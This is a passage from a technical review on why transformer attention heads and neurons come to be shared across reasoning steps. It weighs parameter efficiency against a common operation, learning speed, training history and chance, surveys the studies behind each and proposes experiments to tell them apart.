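| 3 | 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
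| 2 | 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |

On the hardest problems, three layers run four times did far better than 12 separate layers, with a quarter of the layer weights. The effect also appears in looped models based on Mamba, an architecture without attention heads. *CHASE* (2026) tested such models on the same kind of task, with expressions of the same three lengths, and reports that four layers run six times beat 24 separate layers at every length.

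Sharing components hurts performance on tasks that require storing many facts. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) trained language models on 250 billion tokens of text and compared looped models with ordinary models of equal size and with others of equal depth. According to Kohli and colleagues, looping favoured reasoning, but looped models were worse than ordinary models of equal depth at memorising and at predicting text. This is expected if parameters limit storage, because a looped model has fewer parameters than an ordinary model of the same depth.

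These experiments show that sharing weights between layers can be very useful, but engineers built the sharing into the networks. Training can't save parameters this way in an ordinary transformer. Even if layers 4 and 20 learned identical weights, the network would still contain both sets, and neither would be available for other computations.

### Written steps bring the same heads back

Chain of thought gives an ordinary transformer much of what looping provides. When a model writes "John Lennon", the result of the first lookup returns to the first layer as the next input. All the layers then run again with the same weights, so the early layers can look up Lennon's wife as they would for a one-hop question. Writing also puts the result in a form the early layers can use, because a written word enters the network as an ordinary input vector rather than the approximate one that Fu and colleagues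 found between loops.

The experiments are consistent with this account. Balesni and colleagues' four models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the intermediate step. With written steps, Johnston and colleagues' networks could always use a fact as a second hop, even if it had appeared only in one-hop questions in training. But they generalised less completely than they would with a single lookup function. They never succeeded with people who had been held out of the first position, and results on other held-out sets were mixed. Johnston and colleagues suspect that the networks had also learned which words tend to appear in each position, and that these patterns competed with the lookup rule.

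The shared heads in Llama-2 7B were found in answers that the model wrote out step by step, so the same copying head was available at every step, at the same depth and with input in a familiar form. A second copying head could take over some of the steps only if training developed it while the first was already handling them. Written steps would therefore probably share many components even in a model with spare capacity.

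By comparison, storing a single copy of the facts would save far more parameters on two-hop questions that a model must answer without writing out intermediate steps. Yet ordinary transformers store the facts twice or fail on these questions. So the amount of sharing doesn't reliably indicate how many parameters sharing would save, and access to a component can matter more than the potential savings. This doesn't show that parameter savings have no effect on training, because the architecture rules out storing the facts only once.

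The depth limit also applies within each written step, because a model has to do several things in order before it produces a word. The four families of heads that Hong and colleagues found in Gemma-2-9B depend on one another's results, so a single head couldn't perform all four functions for the same word, no matter how scarce heads are. The model can use its rule-locating heads again only after it has written something, and they did become active again at that point. The use of separate heads within a step therefore doesn't count against the efficiency explanation, and sharing heads between steps supports it only weakly.

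## Explanations that do not depend on saving parameters

A model that writes out its reasoning can use every head again at each step, but that doesn't explain why training would give two roles to one head. Limited capacity is one possible reason, and there are at least four others. The steps may need the same operation, a head with several roles may learn faster, later skills may build on heads that formed early, or one head may end up with two roles by chance.

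### One operation behind different steps

Induction heads are the best-studied example of a general operation. Suppose a text contains "the keys belong to Ada Novak" and later "so they asked Ada". An induction head helps the model predict "Novak". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Novak" attends to the word before it and writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream at "Novak".
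2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" forms a query that matches this information. It attends to "Novak" and copies it.

Without the earlier head, the query from the second "Ada" would have nothing to match at "Novak". The procedure doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the same pair of heads can continue any repeated sequence.

Researchers keep finding induction heads in tasks that look different. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) lists three tasks for which these heads proved critical: learning from examples in a prompt, repeating items from a list, and the Mary-and-John task. The same study examined heads in Llama-2 7B that other researchers had selected with a sentence-repetition task. These heads attended strongly to the repeated word in sentences that offer one option twice, but not in control sentences. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias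 in transformers and large language models* (2025) describes a small transformer trained on pairs of neighbouring items from a chain of relations. The network solved the task by finding a match in the prompt and copying the answer, even though the task looks like reasoning about relations.

Induction heads can explain only part of how a model solves the puzzle about Max. After the model writes "Lempuses are", an induction head can find the same words in the question and copy "tumpuses". But after the model writes "Max is a" for the second time, a literal match leads back to "Max is a lempus", when the correct next word is now "tumpus". An induction head can help with this inference only if other components have already linked lempuses to tumpuses or direct the head to a different match.

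Another result from Dutta and colleagues fits this account. They translated each head's output at each word into a vocabulary word, then counted how often the two words appear next to each other somewhere in the text. An induction head would score highly on this measure. The high scores were in the second half of the model, and the pattern looked much the same at all ten steps. This suggests that these heads behave similarly across different kinds of step, although the measure is not causal.

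A common operation explains why one head *can* serve several steps. The efficiency argument also relies on a common operation, as its second premise, so evidence that two steps both involve copying supports the two accounts equally. They differ over why the network doesn't have a separate copying head for each step. According to the efficiency account, the extra head would use weights that are more useful elsewhere. According to the common-operation account, sharing is the default, because an induction head responds to any repetition and the network would have to learn something extra to confine it to one kind of step.

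However, models have many heads that copy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and others, who removed heads from a model in order, starting with those that copy least. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads contribute to it. Such a model doesn't store copying just once, so two steps that both need copying could easily use different heads. The ability to find an earlier match distinguishes induction heads more clearly than copying does, so a common need for matching explains sharing better than a common need for copying.

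If networks reuse components because tasks require common operations, more similar tasks should share more components. Li and Subramani cite two studies that fit this prediction. Lan, Torr and Barez found that related sequence-continuation tasks rely on a common sub-circuit, and Mondorf, Wold and Plank found overlapping circuits for similar string edits. But Li and Subramani also warn against treating shared components as evidence of a shared method, because their own circuits for addition and for science questions overlapped heavily. This explanation also makes a stronger prediction, which few studies have tested, that a shared head follows the same input-to-output rule in each of its roles.

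### Shared parts learn faster

Training corrects an attention head's weights wherever the head affects the prediction error. A head that copies words at ten steps of an answer therefore receives ten times as many corrections as a head reserved for one step. The shared head should learn sooner, regardless of how many other heads the network has.

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, worked out the mathematics for a simplified network. It has M groups of inputs and M groups of outputs, and each combination of an input group and an output group is a task, so there are M² tasks. All of them require the same mapping. The network can solve them with one hidden pathway for everything or with a dedicated pathway for each task, and both solutions reach zero training error. Let P be the number of tasks that use a pathway, B₁ the strength of its input and output weights,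 and B₂ the strength of its hidden weights. Then

τ · dB₁/dt = (√P / M²) · B₁B₂ · (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ · dB₂/dt = (P / M²) · B₁² · (S − B₁²B₂D)

where τ sets the time scale, S is how strongly the inputs predict the correct outputs, and D is how much the inputs vary. With M = 10, the first factor in both equations is 0.01 for a dedicated pathway. For a pathway that serves all 100 tasks, it is 0.1 for the outer weights and 1 for the hidden ones. At equal strength, the shared pathway's hidden weights therefore grow 100 times as fast.

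The term in brackets is the remaining error. In a network with both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown much, and then no error is left to drive their growth. The network therefore keeps relying on the shared pathway, even though it has room for the dedicated ones.

The shared pathway's advantage depends on training enough combinations and starting with small weights. When Saxe and colleagues trained networks on only some of the combinations, the shared pathway won reliably once training covered about 40% of them. The networks then performed well on combinations they had never seen, including in tests with rotated images of digits and everyday objects. Networks with large starting weights learned the trained combinations just as well, but they kept separate representations for each input group and failed on new combinations.

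The researchers also specified in advance which inputs and outputs were active for each example, so these networks didn't have to learn any routing. The networks that Csordás and colleagues trained on two separate sums had to learn the routing themselves, and they mostly handled the sums separately. A shared part can only learn faster than separate parts if the network can route both tasks through it early enough.

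*Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) removed the fixed routing. The network received the name of an item and one of three contexts, and had to list the item's properties. Some properties were the same in every context, and others applied in only one. The network had more neurons than it needed and no penalty on its weights, so neither a shortage of neurons nor weight decay could have caused it to share neurons.

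The network shared neurons across contexts anyway. Some neurons were active in all three contexts and the rest in exactly two. In the versions with four and five contexts, the more selective neurons were active in all contexts but one. Jarvis and colleagues combined proof and simulation to show that this arrangement learns faster than any other such a network could adopt. The sharing continued when they added a second hidden layer, and the first layer then served every context.

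This is some of the clearest evidence that sharing doesn't require saving parameters. However, the shared neurons differ from a general copying head because each group also produces outputs that are wrong for the current context, which other groups learn to cancel. The network also has no attention heads, and its task is much simpler than a reasoning problem.

The evidence for transformers is more about how fast they learn than about which components they use. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. With most rules, a network makes no visible progress for a long time and then improves suddenly. The table shows the average number of training steps before that improvement. In the parity task, the answer depends on two of ten inputs, and the network has to learn which two.

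| Kinds of task trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 |

Kim and colleagues kept the total number of examples per step constant, so with six tasks, each supplied only a sixth of them. The network therefore needed about a hundredth as many linear regression examples as when it learned that task alone. They attribute the gain to a structure shared by the tasks, which the network learns faster when several tasks require it.

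The experiments measured how fast the networks learned, not which heads the tasks shared. The same speed-up appeared in Mamba and Hyena, two architectures without attention heads, so whatever the tasks share in those networks must be something else. One exception was a task based on random automata (simple machines that generate symbols by rule), which helped the network learn the other tasks but did not itself become easier.

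Faster learning and better generalisation often go together, but generalisation to new cases is a consequence of sharing, as saving parameters may be. A head that works on cases the network has never seen becomes useful only later, such as when someone gives the model a puzzle about tumpuses. Gradient descent uses only the error on the current training text, so it can't respond to that benefit in advance. The stronger training signal that speeds up learning, however, is present from the start. Rare cases that do occur in training are different, because a head already trained on common cases can lower the error on a rare case the first time it appears.

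Unlike the scarcity account, this one predicts that sharing will continue when heads are plentiful. Both predict more sharing when researchers add related tasks to a network of fixed size, because the added tasks increase the training signal for a shared head and the competition for heads.

### Heads that form early and stay in use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, reports that induction heads emerge abruptly during training, together with a sharp improvement in learning from the prompt. Skills that develop later can therefore build on them. This reuse is likely to matter most if new attention patterns are hard to learn, and there is evidence that they are.

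*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of Pythia models from just before and just after they learned a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence. Running the earlier version with the later version's attention patterns in up to 16 heads recovered most of the new ability. The earlier version mainly lacked the right attention patterns, and the rest of the network was almost ready. A network can learn a skill sooner if the skill can use an attention pattern the network already has.

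*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) is the most detailed study of one strategy using another's parts. ("Coopetition" means cooperation between competitors.) Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. Each sequence showed two handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

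The network could solve this by finding the matching character in the sequence and copying its label, which is in-context learning, or by learning during training which label goes with which class. To see which method a network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence. A network using in-context learning then gives the swapped label, while one using knowledge from training gives the usual label.

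The networks first used in-context learning, then gradually switched to a hybrid strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. In the hybrid strategy, a network uses what it has learned about the classes to choose one of the two labels in the sequence and copies it, so it fails when neither label is correct.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one. To confirm this, Singh and colleagues combined first-layer weights from many points in training with the second-layer weights from the end. After the initial period of learning, these combinations behaved like the original network at each point, so the second layer's function had hardly changed while the strategy did.

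The later strategy seems to recruit heads that the earlier one built, but two further experiments suggest that the later strategy's weights can also help a network learn the earlier one. When the researchers used data that only in-context learning could solve, the networks made little progress for a long time. They learned quickly when given the second-layer weights from a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. Those weights might still have been shaped by the in-context learning that came before, so the researchers also took second-layer weights from a network trained on data that only the hybrid could solve. This worked too, but only with weights taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Before then the weights had not developed enough, and afterwards they had probably become too specialised.

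Help therefore also went from the strategy that wins in the end to the one that appears first. The hybrid strategy develops slowly, and on the way it trains second-layer heads that in-context learning can use at once. Singh and colleagues reproduce this in a small mathematical model with four vectors and the loss

(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer, a for the first layer's contribution to in-context learning, and d for its contribution to the hybrid. Asterisks mark the target values, and ⊗ combines vectors so that the product is right only if all of them are. The term with α penalises having both a and d, and μ makes in-context learning slightly worse in the long run. The researchers gave d 160 dimensions and a only 20, so d takes longer to learn. In simulations, a forms first together with b and c, and later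 shrinks to zero as d replaces it, while b and c remain.

When μ = 0, the faster strategy stays. To test this in real networks, the researchers made one of the labelled characters identical to the character to be classified, which makes matching easier. In-context learning then persisted in both the two-layer networks and 12-layer transformers.

The study shows that heads can keep their operation while the strategy that depends on them changes, but it is not evidence that scarcity was irrelevant. The networks had to store 12,800 classes with 64-dimensional vectors, and the researchers suspect that the second-layer heads hold these associations in superposition. The two strategies are also alternative solutions to one task, while reasoning steps have to work together. The second-layer heads copy labels under both strategies, so the study is another example of a common operation.

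A model's training history can preserve duplicate components as well as shared ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examines models that are made deeper during training by copying blocks of layers. Most of the strongest induction heads in the finished model came from copies of early induction heads. These copies continued to train and could have taken on other functions, but they remained induction heads. The number of induction heads in a model therefore reflects how the model was grown, not only how many the task requires.

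Li and Subramani tracked circuits through the training of a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, and found that "reuse" was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. By reuse they mean consistency across prompts for the same task, so the result doesn't show whether different tasks shared more or fewer components early in training, and it doesn't support this account. The model's accuracy was also around chance for most of training, so many of the early circuits may come from a model that couldn't yet do the tasks.

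If training history is the main cause, changing the order in which a network learns its skills should change which skills share heads. Muşat's 24-layer network learned one link of a chain at a time and reused its earlier heads, which is consistent with this explanation, but Muşat did not try a different order.

### Roles that meet by chance

Unrelated features can also come to share a neuron by chance. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that this can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism in a small network trained to reproduce its input. The input has n features, the hidden layer has m ≥ n neurons, and each training example contains exactly one feature.

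Before training, the weights are random. For each feature, one neuron happens to have the largest weight. Training then increases each of the feature's weights in proportion to its size, while an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity reduces all of them by the same amount. If w is a weight's absolute value, L the squared length of the feature's weight vector and λ the strength of the penalty, the weight changes at the rate

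(1 − L) · w − λ

If L = 0.95 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows, because 0.05 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.005, while a weight of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. As L approaches 1, the threshold between growing and shrinking rises until only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

Now suppose two features, say dogs and aeroplanes, have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature disturbs the output for the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the disturbance is negative, and the output layer sets negative values to zero. Neither feature then affects the other's output, so training leaves both on the neuron.

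Two features have the same largest neuron with probability 1/m, and their signs differ half the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of shared neurons is about

n(n − 1)/2 · 1/m · 1/2 ≈ n²/4m

With 256 features, this gives 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The team trained networks across this range and found numbers close to the formula's predictions. The expected number doesn't fall to one until the layer has about 16,000 neurons, but scarcity stops being a reason to share at 256 neurons, one for each feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* adds that noise in the neurons' activity can also lead to this kind of sharing.

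The result depends on a design in which no example contains two features, so a neuron with two roles never has to perform both at once. If the features often occurred together, interference would probably separate many of the pairs. The team acknowledges that the L1 penalty on activity is also uncommon in language-model training, though they expect other causes to concentrate features on single neurons too. In a trained network, we can't tell how a neuron came to respond to several features just from the fact that it does. Shi and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise when the network stores its features at right angles to one another but not along the axes of individual neurons.

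Accidental sharing should be easier to sustain in attention heads than in these neurons, because two roles can use separate dimensions of one head and needn't compete for its attention if they belong to different kinds of text. But the process in which one neuron takes over a feature may have no counterpart in heads. When Baherwani and colleagues transferred attention patterns, they found that the new abilities depended on several heads rather than one.

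Chance affects which heads form and when. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs at each of five model sizes, with different random starting weights in each run. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the repeated sequence, and those that did learned it at very different times. In a separate experiment with one-layer transformers, the random starting weights also changed the order in which the networks learned the parts of a task. Nobody has yet shown that two unrelated roles can begin on the same head by chance and stay there even though other heads are free.

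Chance could explain some sharing of heads. If a model assigned 1,000 unrelated operations at random to 1,024 heads, one head each, about 490 pairs of operations would share a head, so we would expect many heads to have two unrelated functions, like the successor head that also completes acronyms. But any particular pair of operations would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a head. Nguyen and colleagues studied three decisions in Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 heads each. If those heads were chosen at random, each pair of decisions would share about 0.9 heads on average. An overlap of one or two heads would therefore need no other explanation, but the much larger overlap in GPT-2 Medium would.

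### Which explanations can hold together

The accounts make different predictions about networks with plenty of heads and about networks trained from different random starts:

| Cause of sharing | When heads are plentiful | Which roles share a head across random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Common operation | Continues | The same roles, if they need the same operation |
| Faster learning | Continues | The same roles, if the network learns them together |
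| Training history | Continues | Varies with the order in which skills form |
| Chance | Declines slowly | Varies, with no relation between the roles |
| Scarce capacity | Declines once each role can have its own head | Mostly roles that interfere little |

Most of these causes can operate on the same head. At least in Saxe and colleagues' network, faster learning even depends on a common operation, since a pathway learns faster by serving many tasks because they all need the same mapping. The head that learns fastest is also likely to be the one already available when the network learns later skills. Chance can determine which head becomes the induction head without explaining why several steps use it.

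Chance is a plausible alternative to parameter scarcity only when an attention head's roles have nothing in common. Such roles can't share an operation, and faster learning is an unlikely reason for the reuse because the roles don't push the same weights in the same direction during training. That leaves chance and parameter scarcity as the main candidates. In either case, a growing network would separate the roles, but the rate would depend on which one caused the reuse.

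Scarcity can also add to the other causes. Two steps might share a copying head because that head formed quickly, and a shortage of heads might then prevent a second one from forming. In that case, saving parameters would help maintain the sharing but would not have started it. If the steps still share the head in a network with unused heads, scarcity isn't needed to explain why the sharing persists, although weight decay might still favour one head over two.

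## Experiments that would separate efficiency from incidental overlap

The competing explanations predict different effects on sharing when researchers change the training. Researchers can test these predictions on small transformers, which need little enough compute to train many times. Several teams have run parts of the necessary experiments, mostly for other purposes.

### What each explanation predicts

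The table considers a single head that performs two roles, such as copying a fact and drawing an inference. Its entries are predictions derived from the mechanisms, and researchers have tested few of these predictions directly.

| Cause of sharing | More heads | Stronger weight decay | New random seed | New task order | Finer units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce capacity | Falls once each role can have its own head | Little change | Pairings vary, mostly among roles that interfere little | Pairings may change | Falls if the roles use separate directions |
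| Weight penalty | Continues | Rises if the roles need the same operation | Same pairings | Little change | Continues |
| Common operation | Continues | Little change | Same pairings | Little change | Continues |
| Learning speed | Continues | Little change | Same pairings | Falls if the tasks don't train together | Continues |
| Training history | Continues | Little change | Pairings vary if skills form in a different order | Pairings change | Continues |
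| Chance | Falls slowly | Little change | Pairings vary at random | Pairings vary at random | Mostly disappears |
| Measurement artefact | Follows the chance level | No consistent change | High for all pairs of roles | No consistent change | Falls to near chance |

Scarce capacity and a weight penalty are both versions of the efficiency explanation. A built-in preference for short descriptions makes the same predictions as a common operation, so these experiments can't isolate it. No single column distinguishes all the explanations. For instance, scarcity and chance both predict that adding heads reduces sharing, while the predictions for a weight penalty and a common operation differ only in the weight decay column.

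That column is also the least certain. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) proves a result for networks that encode several variables and read each one back. For a fixed encoding size, the penalty on squared weights is lowest when each variable has its own neurons. Weight decay should therefore separate unrelated variables, even though one shared head has a lower penalty than two specialised heads that do the same thing.

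Two experiments on small networks found the opposite tendency. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the data were too simple for a second head to help much, and weight decay shrank it. The two heads then stopped dividing the vocabulary between them and both covered all of it, with one making small adjustments to the other's output. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) found that reducing weight decay produced more single-purpose neurons in a network trained to compute absolute values. An experiment on reasoning steps should therefore vary weight decay both for steps that need the same operation and for steps that don't.

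### Training matched models with different numbers of heads

The most direct test of scarcity keeps the tasks fixed and varies the number of heads. The tasks should form pairs of known similarity:

- **Same operation:** find an earlier mention of a name and copy the word after it, or do the same with a colour.
- **Partly the same:** find an earlier mention of a letter and copy the letter after it, or find the earlier mention and write the next letter of the alphabet after that one.
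- **Nothing obvious in common:** find and copy a word, or decide which of two numbers is larger.

A suitable network has four layers, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads per layer. Giving each head 32 dimensions keeps it at 4 × 256 × 32 = 32,768 parameters at every network size. Ten seeds per size make 50 training runs. If scarcity causes sharing, sharing should fall as heads are added, particularly in the pair of tasks with nothing in common. Each task should have its own position in the text, unlike in the experiment by He and colleagues.

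To measure sharing, researchers can select the most important heads for task A and ablate them during task B:

sharing = (damage to B from A's heads − damage from random heads) / (damage to B from B's heads − damage from random heads)

A score of 0 means that A's heads matter no more to B than random heads do, and a score of 1 means that they matter as much as B's own. In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on five tasks and removed 30% of its heads at a time. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another was 80.7% with random heads removed, 58.2% with that task's own top heads removed, and 65.9% with the top heads for classifying news topics removed. Their figures give a score of (80.7 − 65.9) / (80.7 − 58.2) = 0.66. With the two tasks swapped, the score is only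 0.12, so an experiment should report both directions.

The same researchers compared pairs of tasks and found that similar tasks separated less, as we would expect if they shared a common operation. They didn't vary the number of heads within one architecture.

The two sets of heads should also be the same size. In their study of evidence counting, Li and colleagues transferred heads selected for one ordering of symbols to another ordering and recovered nearly all of the effect, with a score of 0.96 out of 1. The reverse transfer scored 0.13, but it involved one head instead of twelve.

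Researchers would need to keep the learning rate constant or test several, since it can affect sharing by itself. Jermyn and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features. At different learning rates, it reached the same loss but had very different numbers of single-purpose neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one such neuron each. The extra sharing in other runs didn't lower the loss, but training didn't remove it.

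A second version of the experiment keeps the network at eight heads per layer and adds unrelated tasks. If scarcity causes sharing, the added tasks should compete for heads and make the original two roles more likely to share one. If sharing happens because it speeds up learning, there is no reason to expect this effect, because unrelated tasks don't provide extra training for the shared head. This version also leaves the network's size and its computation per token unchanged.

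Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to vary capacity. They replace an MLP block with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers can therefore add parameters with little extra computation per token. If a shortage of parameters causes sharing, components should be more specialised in these models.

Some results fit this prediction. The toy models in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) had more single-purpose neurons than ordinary networks. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports a similar difference in language models. A classifier that used one neuron from an expert could often detect a concept nearly as well as one that used many, but a single neuron in an ordinary model was much less informative.

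But whole experts can remain widely shared. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) found that two models, OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used the same small group of experts across subjects for words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the", while technical terms were spread over many experts. General-purpose work seems to stay in shared experts even when the model has many alternatives, which is what we would expect if that work relies on a common operation. The evidence is indirect, because different neurons within one expert may handle different words, and because a router changes how a network learns as well as how many parameters it has.

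### Measuring what sharing is worth

How much worse would a network do if its steps couldn't share heads? To find out, researchers can give each head h a gate z_ht between 0 and 1 for each step t, and multiply the head's output by that gate whenever the network is at that step. The network then trains on

loss = prediction error + λ · Σ_h Σ_(t<u) z_ht · z_hu

The second term is large when a head has open gates for two steps, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The comparison network has the same gates but λ = 0, so both networks receive the same information about the current step.

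If the penalty is too weak, a nearly closed gate can still pass a useful signal. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which penalises neurons shared between classes of images, notes a similar problem with small remaining activations. Researchers can prevent this leak by setting all but each head's largest gate to zero towards the end of training, then training the weights a little longer. If the penalty is too strong, the network may stop doing useful work. *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts* (2025) describes this for a penalty on using complex experts, which a network can minimise by skipping all computation.

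The researchers compare the two networks at equal size to measure how much separation increases the loss. They then add heads to the penalised network until its loss matches that of the original comparison network. The number they add is the number of heads that sharing saves.

Suppose a network has 32 heads in total, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 64 dimensions per head, so each head has 4 × 512 × 64 = 131,072 parameters. The losses below are invented averages over ten seeds. The last two columns show two possible results for the sharing score in the network that is free to share.

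| Heads | Loss, sharing allowed | Loss, sharing penalised | Gap | Sharing score, case A | Sharing score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.200 | 1.230 | 0.030 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 1.188 | 1.200 | 0.012 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 1.180 | 1.181 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The penalised network needs 40 heads to reach the loss that the unpenalised network reaches with 32. Sharing therefore saves eight heads, or about 1.05 million parameters. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.004 across seeds, its standard error is 0.004 / √10 ≈ 0.0013, so the gap at 64 heads could easily be zero.

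In case A, sharing disappears along with its value, as scarcity predicts. In case B, the network shares as much as before even though sharing no longer lowers the loss. Scarcity can't be what maintains it, which leaves a common operation, learning speed, training history or weight decay. Other results would have different readings:

- If there is no gap even at 32 heads, sharing saves nothing that the network can use, however many heads the steps have in common.
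- If a gap remains however many heads the penalised network gets, sharing has some other benefit. A shared head learns from the examples of both steps, for instance. If longer training closes the gap, faster learning is the likely benefit.
- If the penalised network does better, the steps were interfering with each other.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on reasoning steps, but there are related experiments. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) divided the rows and columns of weight matrices into groups and trained networks to keep their squared weights within matching groups. A one-layer transformer with fully separate groups could still solve modular addition completely. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 small with its MLP neurons in four groups. About 30% of an ordinary model's correct predictions needed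 all four groups, compared with about 1% of the separated model's.

Golechha and colleagues report no decrease in overall performance, which suggests that a network can be separated into groups with very little loss. However, their penalty applies to connections between groups regardless of the task, so one group can still be used for several tasks. They leave grouping attention heads to future work.

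In the last part of fine-tuning, Li, Wang and colleagues let each task update only the attention heads that mattered most to it. Performance improved without added parameters, so more separation seems to have helped. But the restriction applied only to updates. Every head still ran on every task, so the result doesn't measure the value of sharing heads.

By contrast, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) found that stronger training noise in small networks produced more separate modules but also a higher test loss. Separation may have raised the loss because neurons were scarce, or the noise may have raised it directly by disturbing gradient descent.

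### Checking whether the same roles pair up

Head 5 in one network has no special connection to head 5 in another, so researchers can compare training runs by pairs of roles but not by head number. Six roles form 15 pairs, so each run gives 15 sharing scores. If the same pairs score highly in run after run, the scores will correlate between runs much more strongly than they do after shuffling the role names.

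A seed usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The experiment should vary these separately, combining five sets of starting weights with five orders for 25 runs. Pairings that change with the starting weights suggest chance, while pairings that change with the order of examples suggest training history. If the pairings stay the same across all runs, the roles themselves are probably the cause.

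The experiment also needs a way to describe heads that applies to every network. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares heads from different seeds by their attention patterns. This works because attention patterns refer to positions in the text, which are the same for every network, whereas the internal directions of two networks don't correspond.

A low sharing score means little if a run has no head for one of the roles, which may happen in some runs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), some trained models had no head of the type under study, some had one, and others had two or more.

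Evidence on consistency across training runs is mixed. In the study of brain-like pathways, tasks did not take consistent routes through the experts across runs under the ordinary loss. By contrast, the arithmetic networks of Shi and colleagues showed the same difference between early and later layers across 30 training runs. Sharing may therefore occur in the same layers from run to run even if the shared components differ.

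### Blocking an early head

If two steps share a head only because that head formed first, preventing it from forming should change the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment in which Olsson and others changed how induction heads form. They built the previous-word head's contribution into the attention calculation, so an induction circuit could form within a single layer.

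Researchers can also prevent induction heads from forming by changing the data. *Patterning* (2026) gave less weight in training to words that an induction head would help predict, which almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Giving those words more weight made the heads form earlier and respond more strongly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) suppressed copying in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters by leaving words that induction could predict out of the loss. It tested whether more abstract forms of learning from the prompt still develop.

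For a test of sharing, this approach has a drawback. Taking away the words that reward copying also takes away practice at any reasoning step that copies. Intervening on attention is more selective. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed the attention pattern of a head throughout training to study what follows from it. The same method could hold a pattern back:

1. Train a network normally, save it often, and find when the shared head begins to matter to each step.
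2. Start again from the same weights and data. Until well after that time, stop every head from attending to the word that follows an earlier match.
3. Remove the block and continue until the loss stops improving.
4. Measure whether the two steps share a head now.

The block has to cover every head, or another head could learn the blocked pattern. A control run should block an unrelated pattern for the same period, such as attention to the last punctuation mark. If the steps share a newly formed head, the sharing didn't depend on the original head forming early. If the steps use separate heads, while those in the control run still share one, training history is the better explanation for the sharing.

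A less drastic version changes only the order of the tasks. One network learns copying first, another learns inference first, and a third learns both together. All three finish with the same mixture of examples, and the total amount of training should be equal.

### Splitting a shared head

The last experiment duplicates a shared head and continues training. Both copies keep the original query and key matrices, so they attend to the same words. Dividing each copy's value and output matrices by √2 halves its output. Together, the copies produce exactly the original head's output, and the total weight decay penalty on their value and output matrices stays the same.

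Widening the head instead would be riskier, because attention scores depend on the head's width and would change even if the added weights were zero. *SoftModel* (2026), which describes ways to enlarge networks without changing their output, measured a resulting shift of 1.27 in the scores.

After further training, there are three main outcomes:

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What it suggests |
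|---|---|---|
| The copies specialise | Ablating each one mostly harms a different step | One head was a compromise between the roles |
| The copies merge | One fades and the other takes over its work | A penalty on weights favours a single head |
| The copies stay alike | Both contribute equally to both steps | Pressure in either direction is weak, or training can't separate them |

The last result is hard to interpret because exact copies can't diverge under ordinary training. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, prove that identical units receive identical gradients and therefore change in the same way. This holds for plain gradient descent and for Adam, the usual method for training language models. They name weight decay as a possible exception, but it would shrink two identical heads by the same amount.

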